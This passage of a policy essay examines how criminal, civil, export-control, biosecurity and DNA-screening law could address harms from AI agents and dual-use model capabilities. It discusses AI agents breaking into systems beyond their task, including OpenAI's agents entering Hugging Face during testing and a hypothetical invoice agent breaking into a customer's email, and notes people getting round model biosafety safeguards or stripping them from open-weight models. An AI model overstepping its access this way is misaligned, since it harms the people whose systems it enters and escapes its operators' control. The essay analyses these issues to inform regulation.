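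Intent was easy to establish in this case because Perplexity designed the agent to enter Amazon. The Act may therefore apply to a company whose agent buys ink with the customer's consent, but may not apply to one whose agents steal credentials without anyone's consent. The injunction would also let a large shop decide which agents its customers can use. Because Amazon has its own shopping agents, this is partly a question about competition, which Congress did not have in mind when it passed a law against hackers.

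### Changing the intent requirement, or adding a duty

Legislatures could close the gap in criminal law by requiring recklessness rather than intent. For example, they could make it an offence to recklessly run software that breaks into someone else's computer. Bailey doubts that amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. But this offence would be neutral, since it would cover Morris's program as well as an AI agent without naming either.

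The better objection is that the offence would cover too many people. An amateur whose badly written web crawler gets into a private database might be reckless in some sense. So might a security researcher who probes a website for flaws, though the Justice Department has a policy, which Bailey helped develop, of not prosecuting good-faith research. Until 2021 it was unclear whether employees who checked their personal email at work were committing a federal crime, so prosecutors' promises of restraint may not reassure anyone. A legislature could limit the new offence to serious damage, but it might then not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

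A recklessness offence would probably also produce a lot of paperwork. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence. Some companies would think harder about the risks, but others would write the analysis without changing their plans.

Civil law could instead treat what an agent does as the act of whoever runs it, much as contract law does. This would turn Ohm's substitution into a rule, and victims would no longer have to show that anyone was careless. Companies already bear similar liability for their employees. It is less clear who should pay when the developer and the user are different people. Suppose a plumber asks an agent to chase an unpaid invoice, and it breaks into the customer's email to find out when the customer gets paid. An employer can train a clerk, but the plumber can't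 inspect the model or know that it might do this. It would be fairer to make the developer liable for conduct that the user neither asked for nor could reasonably have prevented.

Neither change would make a company notice what its agents are doing. OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. Anthropic looked through its records only after OpenAI's announcement. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. These facts are the best evidence for a special duty on those who run agents to monitor them, keep records, and promptly tell a regulator and anyone whose systems the agents enter. HSF Kramer suggests that companies decide in advance who may authorise reduced safeguards, how to test containment and what evidence to keep. A legislature could make those precautions compulsory for tests of hacking ability.

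Such a duty need not mention AI. It could apply to anyone who runs software that can break into computers without step-by-step human direction, including security companies with automated attack tools. It would need a limit, so that the plumber does not have to file reports because an agent sends his invoices. But it should cover a company that removes an agent's safeguards to test how well it can attack, because that company has chosen to take an unusual risk.

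The duty would do little about someone who downloads a capable model and runs it anonymously to rob people, since that person would not file reports. Existing computer crime law suits that case much better because a robber has the intent it requires.

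## Dual-use capabilities and existing controls on dangerous technology

Computer crime law can punish offenders after a crime, but punishing someone after an epidemic is too late to prevent the harm. Governments have therefore spent decades trying to keep dangerous organisms, equipment and research from people who might misuse them. AI makes this harder because many of a model's abilities are dual-use. A model that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to someone planning a poisoning, and it can answer thousands of people at once.

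Experts disagree about how useful this help is. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports fears that AI could design dangerous DNA that today's checks would not recognise, but notes that someone would still have to make the DNA and test whether it worked. Vaccine researchers can also ask many of the same questions as terrorists. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people it described as "working scientists" had got round the biological safeguards on its models, and it did not assert that they meant any harm.

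### A treaty about purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The ban applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon designed with AI is as illegal as any other. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, finds that this definition went largely uncontested for decades. Advances in gene editing, DNA synthesis and AI have since put it under pressure.

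A purpose test works better for weapons than for AI models. A general-purpose model has many peaceful uses, so a country doesn't break the treaty by letting a company build one. The American statute that implements the treaty makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. A company that carelessly released a dangerous model would lack that knowledge, much as OpenAI apparently lacked it when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

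The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Countries later negotiated a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, told a UN committee that the treaty still lacked a formal verification mechanism after half a century. That year's talks on strengthening the treaty ended in procedural deadlock, according to the peace research institute SIPRI.

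In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software cannot create a regime that the members have not agreed to, although it could help them collect and compare information. Inspectors would look mainly for government programmes and would be unlikely to notice an individual working on a laptop.

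### Export controls on model weights

Export controls rely mostly on lists. A government describes a machine tool, a virus or a kind of software, gives it a code, and requires a licence to send it to certain countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration added an entry for the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer knowing.

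The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination. The government would presume against granting one unless the weights were going to a listed ally such as Canada or Germany, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. This was sensible, because controlling a model less useful than a free one protects nobody. But the rule would have covered fewer closed models whenever open models improved. If five closed models had been above the threshold and a Chinese company had published one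 that beat three of them, only two would have needed a licence. The rule also left developers free to publish powerful models, even though publication cannot be reversed.

Companies never had to comply with the rule because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

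The replacement that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to supply "significant" computing power from advanced American chips to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for exporting the chips and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

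This may slow down a Chinese company that wants to train its own model in a Malaysian data centre, but it won't affect somebody who asks an existing chatbot for help with a weapon. The 2025 rule would not have affected that person either, because a chatbot's user receives only answers, not the model's weights.

### The attempt to control hacking software

Export controls came closer to covering a capability in 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. The term roughly means programs that get past a device's protections to take data or run unauthorised commands. The Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each country writes the shared lists into its own law. Campaigners had pressed the British government to act after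 the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts.

The wording covered spyware sold to a dictator, but also much of what security researchers do to show a manufacturer that its product has a flaw. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* reports that when the US Commerce Department proposed to adopt the wording in May 2015, companies and civil society groups objected that it would discourage defensive research and harm national security. The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump* reports that the wording had already deterred a company from sponsoring a hacking contest and a British student from continuing his research. Researchers could have needed a licence even to describe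 a flaw to a colleague overseas.

The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to change the wording. An attempt failed in 2016, but in December 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. Grooten (2017) welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. The United States brought its own version into force only in 2022, nine years after the members first agreed on the controls.

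The drafters tried to describe attackers' tools by what they do, but defenders' tools do the same things. The exemptions improved the rule by naming activities that deserved protection, but the members could write them only after researchers had explained how they do their work. Anyone drafting controls on AI models with hacking skills will face the same problem.

### Oversight of pathogen research

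Biological research has its own controls, because some experiments make an organism more dangerous in order to understand it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, forbids federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review proposals that might have such a result, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

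Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens and experiments, while this one defines its scope by what the research could lead to. That should help it last, since a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. Koops and Bennett Moses might approve of this drafting, which is abstract enough to cover new techniques but concrete enough for a review committee to apply.

However, the policy binds only institutions that receive federal funding. Others are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, and stopping all such research would need further legislation, according to a footnote. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the development of software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. If a federally funded university plans to build an organism designed by software, the policy covers the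 university's work but places no duties on the company that wrote the software.

Leaving out computational work makes sense because a design cannot infect anybody. A review board of laboratory safety experts would also know little about how to evaluate a language model. The White House plans to convene a group to monitor AI in the life sciences, but for now no biosafety official is responsible for assessing what a new model can do.

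### Screening DNA orders or testing models

Someone who wants to build a biological design will often need synthetic DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialist companies, so those companies are a convenient place for a check.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on orders for synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check who their customers are, compare orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a list of dangerous sequences, and report suspicious orders. New laboratory machines that print DNA must run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

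The check works the same way whether a biologist, a chatbot or a specialised program designed the sequence, so it does not need a definition of AI and will not go out of date when somebody releases a better model.

A rule that developers must test their models applies earlier. The EU's AI Act already requires such testing for models with systemic risk, and the American state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Typically, specialists ask the model for help that a weapon-maker might want and judge whether its answers go beyond what an ordinary search would find. If they do, testing makes people safer only when the developer acts on the results, by training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, or limiting who may use it.

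| Route to harm | Screening DNA orders | Testing models and adding safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner follows a chatbot's advice and orders a known dangerous sequence | Covered, if the supplier screens | Covered, if the safeguards hold |
| A trained biologist orders the same sequence without using AI | Covered, if the supplier screens | Missed |
| A specialised AI tool designs a dangerous sequence unlike any on the list | Possibly missed | Missed, unless the rule includes specialised tools |
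| Someone obtains a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory | Missed | Covers only the advice |
| Someone makes a poison that requires no DNA | Missed | Covers only the advice |
| Someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and then orders DNA | Covered, if the supplier screens | Covered only if testing stopped publication |

The third row is a problem for both rules. Specialised biological tools usually take far less computation to train than the 10^26 operations in the state laws, so rules on frontier models would not cover them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a watermark that Google DeepMind has developed for proteins designed by AI, which could help suppliers recognise those proteins, although a criminal would prefer a tool without it.

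Screening also has gaps unrelated to AI. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes several specialists on the new US policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that a buyer could split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees anything alarming. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover DNA-printing machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress, but doubts that the agency writing the standards will have enough money.

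By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose 80 out of 100 suppliers screen, and nine in ten of those recognise a particular dangerous order. Then 72 would stop it and 28 would send it. A criminal who chose a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of success, but one who knew which 20 did not screen could go to one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep outsiders from finding out which suppliers are lax.

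Model safeguards could reduce that risk further. If they stopped half of the people who needed a chatbot's help, and screening worked independently of them, the chance of success would fall from 28 to 14 per cent. If a developer then published an equally capable model, people could remove the safeguards and the figure would return to 28 per cent. Running its own models allowed Anthropic to discover that scientists were getting round its safeguards, but nobody could monitor the questions people put to a published model.

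Open-weight models therefore make DNA screening more valuable and model safeguards less so. They also make testing before release more important, because a developer can correct a mistake afterwards only if it has kept the weights private. Testing cannot do much, however, if a developer in another country publishes a model without testing it.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies give up little by asking for requirements on another industry. However, leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed too, partly because firms that screen compete with firms that do not. Bills in both houses would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers.

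### Restricting access to models that can hack

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which nearly everybody has. A bank's engineers and a criminal may also ask a model for the same list of weak points in the bank's software.

In June 2026 the US government tried to use export controls to restrict access to AI models themselves. A Commerce Department order of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami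 Herald (2026).

The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. The department also restricted every foreigner in the world under a rule about military intelligence in particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

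On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Days later the department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW.

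Defenders who get a model early can fix flaws before criminals use it to find them. Suppose a model can find a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use. The program's maker needs a week to write a repair, and the hospitals need four more weeks to install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals have five weeks to exploit the flaw, but if the maker gets it five weeks early, the hospitals will have repaired the flaw before criminals can use the model to find it.

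But the government has to choose the defenders, and it will miss some. A German water company or a volunteer who maintains free software may need the model as much as an American power company does. Americans use many of the same programs as people abroad, so a flaw that a foreign engineer misses for lack of the model leaves them exposed too. The Wassenaar negotiators ran into this problem and had to exempt researchers who share information across borders. The defenders' head start also lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. After that, repairing software is the only measure that works against every attacker.

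Congress was uneasy about how the government had made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026). In August a group of senators asked what legal authority the government had relied on and whether restrictions might push customers towards Chinese models (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They wanted a framework that was "public, durable, and technically grounded" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 is not public because it depends on a classified test.

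Export controls would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI was testing its own models, so nobody sent anything abroad or gave a foreigner access.

### Whether the older controls are enough

People who think general dual-use controls are enough can argue that advice alone does not cause an epidemic, because somebody still has to obtain materials and work with them successfully. A check on materials works against a beginner with a chatbot, an expert with a textbook, and a foreign agent with a model unknown to American regulators. It also keeps working after a developer publishes a model's weights, when rules on models are largely ineffective.

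On this view, the main weakness of the existing controls is that they cover too little, and legislatures can fix that without mentioning AI. Congress could require every DNA supplier to screen every customer, and apply the research policy to privately funded laboratories. Restrictions on models would mostly burden scientists and security engineers with innocent questions, as the intrusion software controls did. For cyberattacks, the government could focus on repairing software and prosecuting criminals, which would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

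The opposing argument starts from the fact that these controls have always let some people through. Societies could tolerate this partly because few people had both the wish and the skill to cause a catastrophe. If 100 people in the world have both, and the controls stop 99 per cent of them, one gets through. If AI gave the skill to 900 more people who already had the wish, ten would get through, even though the controls worked as well as before. Keeping the number at one would mean stopping 99.9 per cent, and it is hard to believe that DNA suppliers in dozens of countries will ever manage that.

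Each of the older controls also applies only after an event that may not happen, such as a shipment, a grant application or the discovery of evidence of a hostile purpose. None of them requires a developer to find out what its model can do before millions of people start using it. When the government decided in June that it had to act within days, it had no law on AI models and stretched an export law instead, which a court might not allow again.

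The opposing argument seems stronger for cyberattacks, where there is nothing like a DNA order to check, than for biological weapons. In both cases it depends on how many people AI would make dangerous, and neither side has a reliable estimate. If models add little to what a determined person could learn from a library, better controls on materials would probably be enough. If models can replace years of training, those controls would not be enough on their own. Only testing the models can show which is true, so supporters of the older controls have reason to want the tests done, at least until the results are clear.
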